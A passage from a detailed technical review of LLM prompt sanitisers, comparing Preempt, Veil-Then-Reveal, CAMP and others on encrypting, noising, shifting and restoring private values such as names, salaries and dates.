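4. The cloud model writes an answer that contains *y*.
5. The recogniser finds *y* in the answer, and Preempt decrypts it with *x* = *D*(*K*, *N*, *y*).

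Veil-Then-Reveal does this with FF1, a standard cipher that splits the digits into two parts and mixes them over ten rounds. The social security number 479-13-8850 splits into 4791 and 38850. In the first round, a function that depends on the key turns the second part into a number, say 8,214. The cipher adds this to the first part (4,791 + 8,214 = 13,005) and keeps the last four digits, 3005. The parts then swap roles for the next round. Anyone with the key can run the rounds backwards, subtracting instead of adding. In Elmahallawy and colleagues' example, the final result is 790-88-0367, with the hyphens in their original places.

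A replacement number can have the right format and still be invalid. In the same set of examples, Maria's card number becomes 2836-7150-2244-1866, which fails the Luhn checksum for card numbers because its sum, 68, is not a multiple of 10. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues note that a designer could require a valid checksum as part of the format.

Names have no fixed format, so Preempt first turns them into numbers, using a list of 1,000 first names and another of 1,000 surnames. If Maria were number 412 and Keller number 087, Preempt would encrypt 412087. A result of 655920 would then stand for first name 655 and surname 920. The encryption ignores gender, so Maria may well be replaced with a man's name. If a name isn't on the lists, Preempt overwrites the last entry of each list with it. This weakens the argument against maps, because Preempt then has to keep the altered lists to restore the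 name.

Roy Chowdhury and colleagues tested whether the format of a replacement matters by having GPT-4 look up facts in 31 short documents. All 31 answers were correct with format-preserving encryption, 24 with random values in the wrong format, and 22 with ordinary encryption. Long random strings evidently cause errors. But the test did not include short labels such as [CARD_1], so it doesn't show that a replacement has to look like a real number.

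Doing without a map also creates a security risk. Once a user deletes the map for a set of randomly chosen surrogates, nobody can reverse them. But anyone who steals a permanent key can decrypt every value that Preempt encrypted with it, including those in the provider's old logs.

### Which ciphers NIST accepts

Preempt uses a cipher called FF3, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) plans to drop. NIST approved FF1 and FF3 in its *Recommendation for Block Cipher Modes of Operation* (Dworkin, 2016). Researchers then found a weakness in FF3, and NIST proposed a repaired version, FF3-1, in a 2019 draft. A later attack worked against FF3 and FF3-1 but not FF1. The second draft of the revised *Recommendation* (Dworkin and Mouha, 2025) therefore keeps only FF1, and a new sanitiser should use FF1 too. In April 2026 FF3 was still formally approved, because NIST listed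 the 2016 edition as final, while FF3-1 had never got beyond a draft.

Format-preserving encryption is also weaker when the format allows few values. The 2016 edition required at least 100 possible values and recommended a million, and the 2019 draft made a million the requirement. Card numbers easily meet it, and Preempt's six-digit codes for names just meet it. Five-digit postcodes have too few possible values, as do dates in Veil-Then-Reveal, which encrypts them as five-digit numbers.

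### Choosing a surrogate from a pool

Veil-Then-Reveal encrypts social security, phone and card numbers, but for names, places, organisations and email addresses it picks surrogates from prepared lists. For Maria Keller, it would go like this:

1. Convert the name to lower case and remove extra spaces, giving "maria keller".
2. Choose suitable lists, here female first names and surnames from the same country.
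3. Feed the name, a label for the list and a counter into HMAC, a function whose output looks random to anyone without the key.
4. Divide the output by the length of the list. The remainder is the position of the surrogate.
5. If another person already has that surrogate, increase the counter by one and try again.
6. Store the surrogate and the original together in the map.

In symbols, the position is HMAC(*K*, *b* ‖ *r* ‖ *v*) mod |*P*|, where *K* is the key, *b* the label, *r* the counter, *v* the name, |*P*| the length of the list, and ‖ means joining strings. Clashes are rare because the lists are long. The company list has 5,392 entries, so when the twentieth company in a conversation gets its surrogate, the chance that the first pick is already taken is at most 19 in 5,392, or 0.35%. HMAC can't be reversed, so the system needs the map to restore the original names.

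The Italian list supplies 16,529 of the 21,396 cities, so about three in four surrogate cities are Italian. In one example, Paris becomes Paesana, and a model asked for hotels in Paesana would give poor advice about Paris.

The system sometimes gets gender wrong as well. It replaced "Richmond Bowie Deckow" with "Samantha Leonard" because "Richmond" was on neither the male nor the female list. The cloud model then wrote that it would "contact her". Restoration put the original name back but left "her" unchanged.

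### Why the key should change between sessions

Preempt's permanent key gives a name the same stand-in in every conversation. Suppose a lawyer asks about a client, Maria Keller, in March and again in June, and she appears as Helen Marsh both times. The provider can usually see that both chats come from the lawyer's account, and it can also tell from the repeated name that they are about the same client. If one chat mentions her employer and the other her age and town, the provider may be able to identify her by combining these details.

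Veil-Then-Reveal avoids this by using a new key for each session. It feeds a master key and the session's identifier into HKDF, a standard function for deriving many keys from one, to produce a session key. It then derives two more keys from the session key, one for encryption and one for choosing surrogates. Marie Curie becomes Ágnes Orosz in one session and Lucie Musil in another, and the provider can't link the two names without breaking the cryptography.

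Elmahallawy and colleagues prove more generally that, when the system encrypts dates instead of shifting them, the stand-ins reveal only the position, type and format of each value, the gender and number of words in a name, and which values repeat within the session. The proof does not cover the surrounding text. If both of the lawyer's chats describe the same unusual lawsuit, a new stand-in will not hide the connection.

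Session keys make it harder to return to old conversations. Veil-Then-Reveal erases its keys and map when a session ends, so it can't restore the names if the user reopens the chat later. SurrogateShield saves an encrypted map for each conversation. It also keeps two copies of the chat, one with real values for the user and one with surrogates for the provider. The second copy is necessary because the sanitiser resends the earlier messages with every new question, and a system that cleaned only the newest message would send the provider the names restored in the earlier ones.

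Assistants with long-term memory need stand-ins that stay the same across sessions. MemPrivacy keeps its map of private values to stand-ins for this reason, because a fact stored about PERSON_1 is useless if that person has a different label next week. However, a fixed label also lets the provider link everything it has stored about that person.

### A test on 10,000 documents

Elmahallawy and colleagues compared Veil-Then-Reveal with Preempt and Rescriber on 10,000 synthetic documents from AI4Privacy. They gave all the systems the same 16,405 detected values, so differences in detection did not affect the results.

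| System | Values replaced | Replaced values it can restore exactly | Stand-ins that are valid for their type | Reused surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preempt | 47.5% | 84.0% | 63.2% | 875 |
| Rescriber | 100% | 100% | 0.6% | 0 |
| Veil-Then-Reveal | 95.2% | 99.9% | 77.3% | 0 |
| Veil-Then-Reveal without format-preserving encryption | 94.9% | 99.9% | 75.5% | 0 |

Preempt replaced fewer than half of the values because it has no method for places, organisations or email addresses. Nearly all the values that Veil-Then-Reveal did not replace were expressions of time without digits, such as "next week". Rescriber's placeholders did best on replacement and restoration. Their validity is near zero by design, because a placeholder such as "[NAME1]" is not meant to look like a real name.

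Preempt used 875 surrogates for more than one name, and could restore only 72.9% of the names it replaced. These figures probably understate how well it would work in normal use. Elmahallawy and colleagues ran the rival systems themselves and had to adapt Preempt, because encrypting one name at a time gave most names the same surrogate. They collected the names from all 10,000 documents and encrypted them in groups of up to 200. Names missing from Preempt's lists take over existing entries, so names in different groups can end up with the same code. Someone sanitising a single letter has only a few names to replace, and would probably see far fewer clashes.

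Format-preserving encryption did little to make account numbers more realistic. In Veil-Then-Reveal, 8.5% of encrypted card numbers were valid, compared with 9.3% in the version without this encryption. Both are close to the 10% of random numbers that pass the Luhn check. For social security numbers, the figures were 48.0% with encryption and 46.9% without. The overall improvement in validity came mainly from dates, so the main advantage of encrypting a card number is that the sanitiser doesn't need to store it in a map.

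## Numbers and dates that the answer depends on

Placeholders fail when the model has to calculate, which is why Maria Keller got a formula instead of a percentage. Format-preserving encryption is worse because it gives the model false numbers to calculate with. If her salary of 62,000 euros becomes 17,305 and the clinic's bill of 1,480 becomes 9,264, the model will answer that the bill is 642% of her monthly pay. The sanitiser can decrypt the two amounts in the reply, but it can't correct "642%" because that figure was never in the prompt.

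How to treat a value depends on the task as well as the value's type, because the same salary can be a label in one task and a quantity in another. Preempt encrypts sums of money in text to be translated, and Roy Chowdhury and colleagues report that it encrypted "6.07" as "7728491.89". This does little harm to a translation, but it would ruin the answer to a question about tax.

The table shows five ways to handle Maria's two amounts.

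| Method | Amounts the provider receives | Answer Maria gets | What the provider learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them | 62,000 and 1,480 | 28.6% | Both amounts |
| Round them | 60,000 and 1,500 | 30.0% | A range for each |
| Add random noise | For example, 64,000 and 1,450 | 27.2% | Roughly what each amount is |
| Ask for a formula | [AMOUNT_1] and [AMOUNT_2] | 28.6%, after a local calculation | That there are two amounts |
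| Multiply both by a secret factor, here 1.3 | 80,600 and 1,924 | 28.6% | Their ratio |

Leaving the numbers in is reasonable if they belong to a client whom the rest of the prompt doesn't identify. It is riskier if they are Maria's own, because the provider knows whose account the prompt came from.

Changing all the amounts together works only if the change preserves what the answer depends on. Multiplying every amount by the same factor preserves percentages. Adding the same sum to every amount preserves differences but changes percentages. For example, adding 10,000 euros to both of Maria's amounts would make the bill 191% of her monthly pay. Neither method works for income tax, which depends on the actual amounts. If the provider knows one real amount, such as the clinic's published price, it can also work out the factor and then the salary.

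Rounding is easy to understand, but it protects some values much better than others. If salaries are rounded to the nearest 10,000 euros, 55,000 and 64,999 both become 60,000, so the provider can't tell them apart. But 65,000 becomes 70,000, so the provider can always tell it from 64,999. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues reject a similar method, replacing the last digits with zeros, because its privacy is hard to quantify. Unlike adding noise, rounding reveals nothing new when the same salary is sent again.

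### Calculating on the user's side

The cloud model often needs only a description of the calculation. A small program on Maria's laptop could put the amounts into her formula and do the division, so the provider would learn neither amount and the answer would be exact. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues mention a similar approach as a possible future improvement to Preempt. Their example is someone who gives a height of 158 cm and a weight of 94 pounds and asks for their body mass index, which has a fixed formula.

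This works less well when the model has to comment on the result. The body mass index in the example is 17.1, below the usual underweight threshold of 18.5. A model given only placeholders can't point this out unless it writes a separate comment for each possible range and the local program picks the right one. Retirement advice would need too many separate comments, so the prompt has to include at least an approximate age and salary.

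### Differential privacy for a single number

Random noise can come with a mathematical guarantee. Local differential privacy limits how much a randomised output says about the input that produced it. "Local" means that the randomisation happens on the user's side. A method *M* satisfies it with parameter ε if, for any two inputs *x* and *x′* and any set of outputs *O*,

Pr[*M*(*x*) ∈ *O*] ≤ e^ε · Pr[*M*(*x′*) ∈ *O*].

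At ε = 1, no output can be more than e (about 2.72) times as likely for one input as for another. A smaller ε means more noise. The rule covers every pair of inputs, so salaries of 62,000 and 620,000 euros must produce similar outputs, and an output like that is nearly useless for calculating anything. (PRISM uses a related method called randomised response.)

Preempt therefore uses a weaker version, metric local differential privacy, which multiplies ε by the distance *d* between the inputs:

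Pr[*M*(*x*) ∈ *O*] ≤ e^(ε·*d*(*x*, *x′*)) · Pr[*M*(*x′*) ∈ *O*].

Now only nearby values have to be hard to tell apart. At ε = 1, an output may be up to 2.72 times as likely for age 46 as for age 47, but up to about 22,000 times as likely for 46 as for 56. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues argue that whether someone is young or middle-aged is less sensitive than their exact age. That seems fair for ages, but with salaries, people often want to hide even the rough amount.

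### How Preempt adds noise

Preempt replaces the true value *x* with a random value from the allowed range. The probability of output *i* is proportional to

e^(−ε|*x* − *i*|/2),

so values close to the true one are the most likely. Suppose the true age is 46 and ε is 1. Then 46 has a weight of 1, 45 and 47 each have 0.607, 44 and 48 each have 0.368, and so on. All the weights add up to about 4.08. Preempt therefore returns 46 with a probability of 1/4.08, or 24%, and an age within two years of it with a probability of 72%.

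Preempt divides the exponent by two because the total of the weights also changes with *x*. Moving *x* by one step changes any single weight, and the total, by a factor of at most e^(ε/2), so the probability changes by a factor of at most e^ε. In the middle of the range the total hardly changes, so Preempt protects most values better than its definition requires, but it also adds more noise.

Preempt splits the noise budget evenly among the numbers in a prompt, so each of *t* numbers gets ε/*t*. With ε = 1, going from one number to five cuts each number's share from 1 to 0.2. The chance that a number's replacement equals its true value then drops from 24% to 5%, and the chance that it is within two of the true value drops from 72% to 22%.

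The protection a given ε provides also depends on the step size. With one-euro steps and ε = 1, the value that replaces Maria's salary of 62,000 euros is within 10 euros of it more than 99% of the time, which hides nothing she would care about. In a conference talk, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues showed Preempt changing a salary from $500,000 to $485,000. With one-dollar steps and ε = 1, a change that large would practically never happen, so the example requires much larger steps or a much smaller ε.

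In the version of their paper published at NDSS, a security conference, in February 2026, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues advise setting the metric version to ε/*l* to give values up to *l* apart the ordinary guarantee at ε. To hide differences of up to 10,000 euros at ε = 1, Maria would need 1/10,000 per euro. The noise would then move her salary by more than 13,900 euros half the time. Even with the exact bill, the model's answer would be below 23% or above 37% about half the time, when the true share is 28.6%, which makes the calculation close to useless.

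Many questions need less precision than Maria's. If someone asks which accounts hold more than $2,000, noise is likely to change the answer only for balances near that amount. At ε = 1, half of GPT-4o's answers to questions about company accounts were within about 4% of the correct figure.

Preempt does not restore noisy numbers, because it keeps no record of the originals. In the talk's example, the user is 50 and earns $500,000, but the restored reply still advises someone "at age 48 earning $485K/yr". That is harmless in general advice, but Maria's letter would dispute a bill for the wrong amount. A sanitiser that kept a map could put the right amount back, but the percentage would still be wrong.

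### Keeping related numbers consistent

Adding noise to each number separately can also make a prompt inconsistent. Suppose someone earns $5,000 a month and $60,000 a year, has $10,000 in annual deductions, and has a taxable income of $50,000. If Preempt added noise to all four numbers separately, the annual salary would no longer be twelve times the monthly one, and the model would have no basis for choosing between them.

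Preempt can avoid this with a "helper string", a note that records how the numbers in a prompt depend on each other. In an example from Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, it works like this:

1. Add noise to the monthly salary, using half the budget, so that $5,000 becomes $5,200.
2. Multiply by 12 to get an annual salary of $62,400.
3. Add noise to the deductions, using the other half, so that $10,000 becomes $9,800.
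4. Subtract to get a taxable income of $52,600.

The second and fourth steps reveal nothing extra, because anyone who sees the noisy values could do the same arithmetic. The budget is also split between two numbers instead of four. With a total ε of 1, this raises the chance that a number stays unchanged from about 6% to 12%. But it matters which number gets the noise, because an error of $200 in the monthly salary becomes an error of $2,400 in the annual one.

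In the current prototype, the user can supply a helper string. The NDSS version suggests that a local model could instead find the relationships between values and arrange them in a graph. Preempt would then add noise only to the starting values and calculate the rest. Relationships such as twelve months in a year are easy to store in advance, but medical and financial formulas are harder to recognise. Without the helper string, the answers may get worse, but the noise still protects the numbers.

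### What the privacy theorem guarantees

Roy Chowdhury and colleagues express Preempt's privacy as a game. An attacker picks two prompts that differ only in their private values. Preempt tosses a coin, sanitises one of them and shows the attacker the result, and the attacker guesses which prompt it came from. The attacker's advantage is

2 · Pr[correct guess] − 1,

which is 0 for pure guessing and 1 for an attacker who is always right. If the numbers in the two prompts differ by at most *l*, the theorem in the April 2025 preprint states that

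advantage ≤ e^(*l*ε) + a negligible term,

where the negligible term covers the encrypted values. This bound is empty. An advantage can never exceed 1, and e^(*l*ε) is never below 1. Software that sent every prompt unaltered would satisfy it too.

The error is visible in the last step of the proof, which limits the chance of a correct guess to 1/2 + e^(ε*d*)/2, a value that is always at least 1. The NDSS version repeats the theorem with this bound and adds another, with the same problem, for prompts in which the detector misses some values.

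The mechanism itself is sound, and the definition of metric privacy does give a useful bound. Each of the *t* numbers uses ε/*t* and differs by at most *l*, so over the whole prompt no output is more than e^(*l*ε) times as likely for one prompt as for the other. Let *p* be the chance that the attacker guesses the first prompt when that is correct, and *q* the chance of the same guess when it is wrong. The advantage is *p* − *q*. The definition requires that *p* ≤ e^(*l*ε)*q* and 1 − *q* ≤ e^(*l*ε)(1 − *p*), and together these give

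advantage ≤ (e^(*l*ε) − 1)/(e^(*l*ε) + 1),

plus the negligible term. This is always below 1. For two ages a year apart at ε = 1, it is 0.46, so the attacker is right at most 73% of the time.

Preempt's noise protects ages better than this bound guarantees. At ε = 1, it hides someone's exact age but not their decade. The best possible attacker can tell 46 from 47 with 62% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. The accuracy rises to 86% for 46 and 51, and to 96% for 46 and 56.

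Preempt's guarantee also covers only one prompt at a time. Preempt uses a fresh privacy budget for each session and keeps no record of earlier noise, so a user who states the same age in 30 prompts gives the provider 30 separate noisy versions of it. The average of those versions would be within a year of the true age about 95% of the time.

### Encrypting a date

Encrypting the digits of a date usually produces an impossible one, such as the 47th day of the 83rd month. There are 10^8 strings of eight digits, but only 73,049 of them are dates between 1900 and 2099. In Veil-Then-Reveal, Elmahallawy and colleagues use a method called rank-then-encipher:

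1. Number the valid dates in order, from 0 to 73,048.
2. Look up the number of the real date and encrypt it as a five-digit number.
3. If the result is above 73,048, encrypt it again, and repeat until it is in range.
4. Write the date with that number in the original layout.

The system turns 1985-07-24 into 1946-10-01, for example, and anyone with the key can reverse the steps. It needs 1.4 to 2.6 encryptions per date on average, whereas repeatedly encrypting the digits until they formed a date took more than 1,000.

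Some dates can be read in two ways. For example, 10/03/1976 is 10 March in Britain and 3 October in the United States. Veil-Then-Reveal replaces it with another ambiguous date, 06/07/2033, so there is no need to work out which country's format the user meant. To do this, it numbers only the dates that allow the same readings as the original.

Encrypting dates separately destroys the relationships between them. One prompt in ShareGPT, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, describes an article published on 12 August 2014 and updated on 6 January 2017. After encryption, the publication date becomes 30 December 1981 and the update date becomes 4 March 1909, which places the update 72 years before publication.

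### Shifting all the dates together

Veil-Then-Reveal can move every date in a document by the same secret number of days, up to 4,000 (about 11 years) in either direction. This preserves the order of the dates and the time between them. The system avoids shifts that are multiples of seven, which would keep every weekday the same, and shifts within 15 days of a whole number of years, which would keep each date at about the same time of year.

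Shifting all dates by the same number of days also lets the sanitiser restore dates that the model calculated. In one example, a patient has a clinic visit on 30 July 2026, and the sanitiser moves it back 3,328 days to 19 June 2017. If the model schedules something 30 days later, it writes 19 July 2017. The sanitiser adds the 3,328 days and gets 29 August 2026, which is 30 days after the real visit. If each date were encrypted separately, the sanitiser would restore the same reply as 30 September 1973.

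However, a shift can move future events into the past. The same patient has a follow-up on 15 September 2026, and today is 13 August 2026. After the shift, the follow-up falls on 5 August 2017, so a model given today's real date will treat it as long over. Veil-Then-Reveal has two remedies. One limits the shift so that every date stays on the same side of today. The other shifts today's date as well, so the prompt gives it as 3 July 2017.

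Elmahallawy and colleagues tested these methods on 97 ShareGPT documents with two dates each, using the small model Llama-3.2-3B.

| Method | Order of dates kept | Past and future correct | Calculated dates correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original dates | 100% | 73.2% | 100% |
| Separate encryption | 53.6% | 24.7% | 0% |
| Common shift | 100% | 5.2% | 97.9% |
| Limited common shift | 97.9% | 75.3% | 94.8% |
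| Common shift, including today | 100% | 77.3% | 97.9% |

Separate encryption kept the order about half the time, as expected by chance. The common shift kept it every time, but dates were correctly placed in the past or future in only 5.2% of documents. The test probably makes this problem look worse than it usually is. With a figure that low, most of the documents probably had one date before today and one after it, so almost any large shift put both on the same side. If a document's dates are all in the past, moving them further back would not cause this error. The small improvement over the original dates in the last row amounts to only four documents.

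Both remedies weaken privacy badly. The limited shift moved dates by only about 34 days, and left them unchanged in 11 of the 97 documents. Shifting today's date preserves the answers best, but a provider that knows the real date can recover the shift, and with it every date in the document. Elmahallawy and colleagues show this in their appendix, although they also write that the method preserves answers "without sacrificing concealment". Any provider knows the date on which a prompt arrives. If the prompt states that today is 3 July 2017 and it arrives on 13 August 2026, the provider can find the shift by subtracting one date from the other.

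Shifting every date by the same amount still reveals the intervals between them. If a document contains a patient's date of birth and the date of a visit, the model provider can work out the patient's age at the visit. If the provider recognises one date, such as that of a well-known event, it can work out all the others. Elmahallawy and colleagues therefore encrypt dates separately by default, and shift them only when the model needs the intervals.

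## Putting the original values back into the answer

A sanitiser can find and replace every private value correctly and still return a bad answer, because restoration depends on what the cloud model writes. The stand-ins have to appear in the reply in a form the sanitiser recognises, and the original values have to fit the sentences around them.

### Three ways to restore

In the simplest method, the sanitiser searches the reply for each placeholder or surrogate and replaces it with the original value from the map. Elmahallawy and colleagues timed this at under a millisecond per reply. Surrogates carry a risk that placeholders don't, because a realistic false value can also appear in the reply by chance. If the sanitiser has replaced Derby with Oxford and the reply recommends a book from Oxford University Press, the user will read "Derby University Press".

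A sanitiser can also decrypt the values with a key, as Preempt does. Preempt has to run its recogniser again to find the encrypted values in the reply, so detection errors matter in both the prompt and the reply. If the recogniser misses an encrypted phone number in the reply, the user gets that number instead of the real one.

Alternatively, a local model can read the reply together with the original prompt and write the final answer. Hide and Seek does this, and PAPILLON uses a more elaborate version. In *PRIV-QA*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use a 1.5-billion-parameter model for this step. Their sanitiser can replace ordinary words as well as private ones, so the cloud model may reason from wrong information. They therefore trained the local model to correct reasoning errors as well as restore the values, while keeping the cloud model's overall line of reasoning.

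A local model can fix a wrong pronoun, which a map or a key can't do, but it can also ruin a good reply. Elmahallawy and colleagues tried Hide and Seek on the question about which degree programmes would best lead to a job at Boeing. The cloud model returned several recommendations. The restoring model, which its developers had trained on translation, reduced them to one Chinese sentence that recommends "the following two courses" and then stops. This method is also slower. Hide and Seek took a median of 1.77 seconds to restore a reply on a powerful workstation.

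A local model can put the right private values into a useless answer. InferDPT, another system in the same tests, changes nearly every word of the prompt before sending it to the cloud model. A local model then writes the final answer from the original prompt and the cloud model's reply. Between 55% and 87% of the private values appeared in these final answers, depending on the cloud model, but the answer to the Boeing question is about a "lotus pattern" and "invisible laundry".

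### Altered, missing and invented placeholders

Beskorovainyi's benchmark of Russian and British documents also tested whether placeholders survive in a model's reply. Two open-weight models, Qwen 3.5 (9 billion parameters) and Gemma 4 (12 billion), stood in for the cloud model. Each summarised every sanitised document and wrote a letter replying to it.

Models sometimes alter placeholders. The Russian tool pii-guard replaces private values with long tags in angle brackets that end in a slash. In one answer, Gemma left out the slash in all 29 tags, and pii-guard restored none of them. A more tolerant program, which looked only for the type and number in each tag, restored all 29. In other answers, models dropped a bracket, swapped angle brackets for square ones, or added a word, as in [YOUR_ADDRESS_1].

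The restoring software therefore largely determines whether an altered placeholder is lost. It is less clear whether models alter long tags more often than short labels. On one set of documents, 9 of 127 answers contained altered tags and 1 of 160 contained altered labels. On the next set, 1 of 121 answers contained altered tags and 1 of 160 contained altered labels.

A lookup cannot restore a value if the model leaves out its placeholder. When Qwen received pii-guard's instructions, it used no placeholders in 25 of 40 answers, and instead described the people and numbers in words or omitted them. With a short generic instruction, it used none in 14 of 40 answers. An answer without placeholders may read well, but the user has to fill in the details by hand.

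Models also invent placeholders that have no entry in the map, so the user sees these labels in the finished text. In replies to Russian certificates, the model sometimes wrote [ORG_2] for an organisation that the document didn't name. In the benchmark's final test, Qwen invented 106 placeholders in 760 answers and Gemma invented none.

Gu, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *PromptGraph*, use strict rules to keep private values out of the wrong places. Their sanitiser sends labels such as [P3], which don't show the type of value, and keeps the types on the user's side. It restores a label only if it passes two checks:

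1. The label's identifier matches an entry in the map.
2. The label is consistent with the private information stored with that entry, such as its type.

PromptGraph leaves rewritten and invented labels as they are, and does not infer where omitted ones belonged. It therefore never inserts a private value just because a label looks roughly right, but it also fails to restore altered labels that are easy to identify. On the British documents, the two models altered 65 labels, and Beskorovainyi's more tolerant engine restored all of them. Gu and colleagues did not measure how many labels PromptGraph leaves unresolved.

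In an early version of Beskorovainyi's engine, restoration could also name the wrong person, because people with the same surname shared a placeholder, so a landlord and a tenant could become one party. Beskorovainyi considers this error worse than a leak because users are unlikely to notice it. The engine now also compares first names, initials and gender, and gives an ambiguous mention its own placeholder.

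### Numbers that the key should leave alone

Preempt can "decrypt" values that it never encrypted. Suppose Maria Keller asks how to complain about her bill, and the reply includes the real phone number of a patients' helpline. Preempt detects the phone number and decrypts it with the key. Maria gets a different number of the same length, which looks fine but doesn't reach the helpline.

Roy Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Their remedy is to give Preempt the original prompt during restoration, so that it decrypts only values that came from that prompt. That should work, but it undermines the main advantage of using a key, because someone has to keep the prompt until the reply arrives, and the prompt contains everything a map would and more.

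### Names whose endings change

A map may hold a name in one grammatical form when the reply needs another. This is a much bigger problem in Russian than in English. The surname Kharitonov becomes "Kharitonovu" in a letter to him and "Kharitonova" in a letter from him. The label [PERSON_1] has no such endings. Beskorovainyi's engine therefore converts each name to its basic form for the map and later to the form the reply seems to need, and either conversion can go wrong.

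The final test used 190 documents per language, which gave 380 answers per model in each language. In UK English, the scoring program counted one failed placeholder in 760 answers. A manual check showed that the engine had restored it correctly and the program had compared it with the wrong person's name.

In Russian, only 94.6% of name placeholders came back correctly with Qwen and 94.7% with Gemma. All 288 Russian failures were in names. They made up only about 1% of all placeholders, but about a quarter of the answers contained at least one. The manual check found these causes:

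| Cause | Failures |
|---|---|
| The engine stored the right name but restored a wrong surname form | 188 |
| The engine stored the name wrongly, as with "Timofya" for Timofey | 82 |
| The engine mishandled a first name missing from its dictionary | 11 |
| The name was right and the scoring program was wrong | 7 |

The wrong surname forms came from a component that the engine borrows from pii-guard. Many were plurals, such as "Kharitony" for Kharitonov.

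Beskorovainyi's earlier scoring missed these errors because it compared the restored name with the entry in the map instead of the name in the original document. If the engine stored "Abramy" for Abramov and later put "Abramy" into the letter, the scoring program counted the name as correct. It also accepted plurals as correct forms of a surname. On the previous set of documents, the engine therefore seemed to have restored every placeholder in 1,520 answers, although 151 of the 1,097 Russian names in its map were wrong. The new scoring lowered the restoration rate for Russian names on that set to between 93.8% and 95.0%.

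Under the old rules, the final Russian result would have looked like 99.8% or 99.9% of all placeholders. The new scoring checks that a value appears somewhere in the restored text, but not that it appears in the right place. The two test models are also small, and larger hosted models may preserve placeholders better or worse.

### What "100% restored" leaves out

Elmahallawy and colleagues report that Veil-Then-Reveal restored the original values for 100% of the surrogates that the cloud model repeated exactly. They tested it on 500 synthetic prompts with three small models, alongside Rescriber, which uses placeholders.

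| Cloud model | Surrogates echoed (Veil-Then-Reveal) | Placeholders echoed (Rescriber) | Echoed stand-ins restored (both) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 42.2% | 48.2% | 100% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 48.7% | 43.0% | 100% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 79.7% | 69.3% | 100% |

The last column was almost certain to be 100%. Restoring a value from an exact copy of its surrogate takes one lookup or decryption, which should fail only if two values share a surrogate or the software has a bug. The calculation leaves out surrogates that the model changes, because they don't count as echoed. If the model shortens "Helen Marsh" to "Ms Marsh", the false name can stay in the user's letter without lowering the score. Beskorovainyi's measure is stricter, because it includes altered placeholders whose type and number are recognisable.

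A low echo rate isn't necessarily a failure, though, because a good reply about a refund may not need to repeat the card number. In a separate test on 1,000 synthetic documents with Llama, 38.2% of the private values appeared in the answers that Veil-Then-Reveal restored, nearly the same as the 38.4% that appeared when the model received the original documents.

The instructions that accompany the prompt also affect the echo rate. In these tests, the cloud model was instructed to treat all names and numbers as synthetic, never to refuse on privacy grounds, and to repeat every identifier exactly. Elmahallawy and colleagues tested the effect of these instructions on 40 prompts full of identifiers. When told only to be helpful, Llama refused 22 of the sanitised prompts and repeated 31 of their 137 surrogates. With the full instructions, it refused 16 and repeated 52. It refused 18 or 19 of the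 original prompts under either set of instructions, so the sanitiser probably did not cause most of the refusals.

### Keeping one map for a whole conversation

Elmahallawy and colleagues did not test long conversations, where restoration needs the map for much longer. If Maria's clinic is [ORG_1] in her first question, the model may still use that label twenty messages later. Beskorovainyi's engine therefore keeps its map in an encrypted file. It also masks names it has already found when they reappear in later messages of the same session.

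Panjwani (2026), in *CAMP*, also keeps one map per conversation, but doesn't replace most values at first. CAMP waits until the details a user has given add up to an identifiable person. Each type of detail has a weight, such as 0.6 for a name, 0.5 for a place, 0.3 for an employer and 0.6 for a salary. After each message, CAMP calculates the score

Σ *w*(*v*) · (1 + *α* · deg(*v*)),

where *w*(*v*) is the weight of type *v*, deg(*v*) is the number of other types that have appeared in the conversation, and *α* is a setting between 0 and 1. The second factor makes each detail count for more when the user has also given others.

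In Panjwani's example, someone talking to a banking assistant gives their name in turn 2, their city in turn 4, their employer in turn 5 and their income in turn 7. With *α* = 0.1, the score rises over these turns from 0.60 to 1.21, 1.68 and 2.60. If the threshold is 2.0, CAMP acts in turn 7. It replaces every value so far with a surrogate throughout the conversation history and sends that version instead. It restores the originals in the replies and discards the map between surrogates and originals when the conversation ends. CAMP replaces social security, card and bank account numbers with [BLOCKED] from the start, so it can't restore them.

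Panjwani tested CAMP on four synthetic conversations about healthcare, hiring, finance and general topics. Tools that treated each message separately exposed an identifiable profile in all four, whereas CAMP replaced the details once the score reached the threshold.

However, CAMP can't take back what it has already sent. By turn 7 of the banking example, the provider has received the real name, city and employer. Panjwani's threat model includes anyone who can read the provider's request logs. They could compare the two versions of turn 2 and see which real name the surrogate stands for. It would be safer to replace names from the first message onward and use the map only to keep the surrogates consistent. Waiting makes more sense for a city or an employer, which a sanitiser might otherwise leave in to get a better answer.

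### Storing a map or only a key

Roy Chowdhury and colleagues prefer a permanent key to a map, partly because of the legal duty to delete stored data and partly for convenience. The key lets a user sanitise three prompts, restore the replies in any order, and restore any of them again a year later.

But a permanent key can make it harder to erase one person's data. Suppose a client asks a law firm to delete their data, and the provider still has old prompts in its logs. If the firm used randomly chosen surrogates, it only has to delete the client's entries from the map. If it used Preempt, the key can still decrypt the client's details, so the firm would have to destroy the key and could then no longer restore any other client's details encrypted with it.

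Giving each session its own key and map limits the damage from deletion and theft. *BodhiPromptShield* (Ma, Wu and Yan, 2026) simulates attacks on a design of this kind. An attacker who read half of one session's map learned half of that session's values. Stealing the session's credentials exposed all of its values but none from other sessions. Only the theft of the master secret exposed every session. These results follow almost directly from the design, and a real system could have other weaknesses.

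### Agents and tools that need the real value

An agent is a language model that works through a task in several steps and calls tools, such as a search engine or a payment service. It copies parts of the prompt as it goes. Ma and colleagues gave a simple test agent 300 documents without replacing the private values. The agent put 49% of the values into search queries, 75% into tool calls and all of them into its memory. If a sanitiser replaces the values first, the copies contain placeholders instead. With the best detector in the study, 3.4% of the values reached the agent's memory.

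A payment service can't send money to a placeholder like [ACCOUNT_1], so the sanitiser has to restore the real value before the payment is made. Ma and colleagues compared early and deferred restoration on 200 tasks from PrivacyLens, a benchmark that measures whether agents reveal secrets while doing their work. Early restoration puts the real values back while the agent is still planning. Deferred restoration waits until the agent has written its final action, such as an email or a payment, and fills in the values just before the tool runs.

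| Method | Protected values readable in the text released to the agent | Identifiers in the final action, as the agent wrote it | Helpfulness (0 to 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | – | 13.7% | 2.42 |
| Early restoration | 51.0% | 4.8% | 2.15 |
| Deferred restoration | 1.6% | 2.7% | 2.26 |

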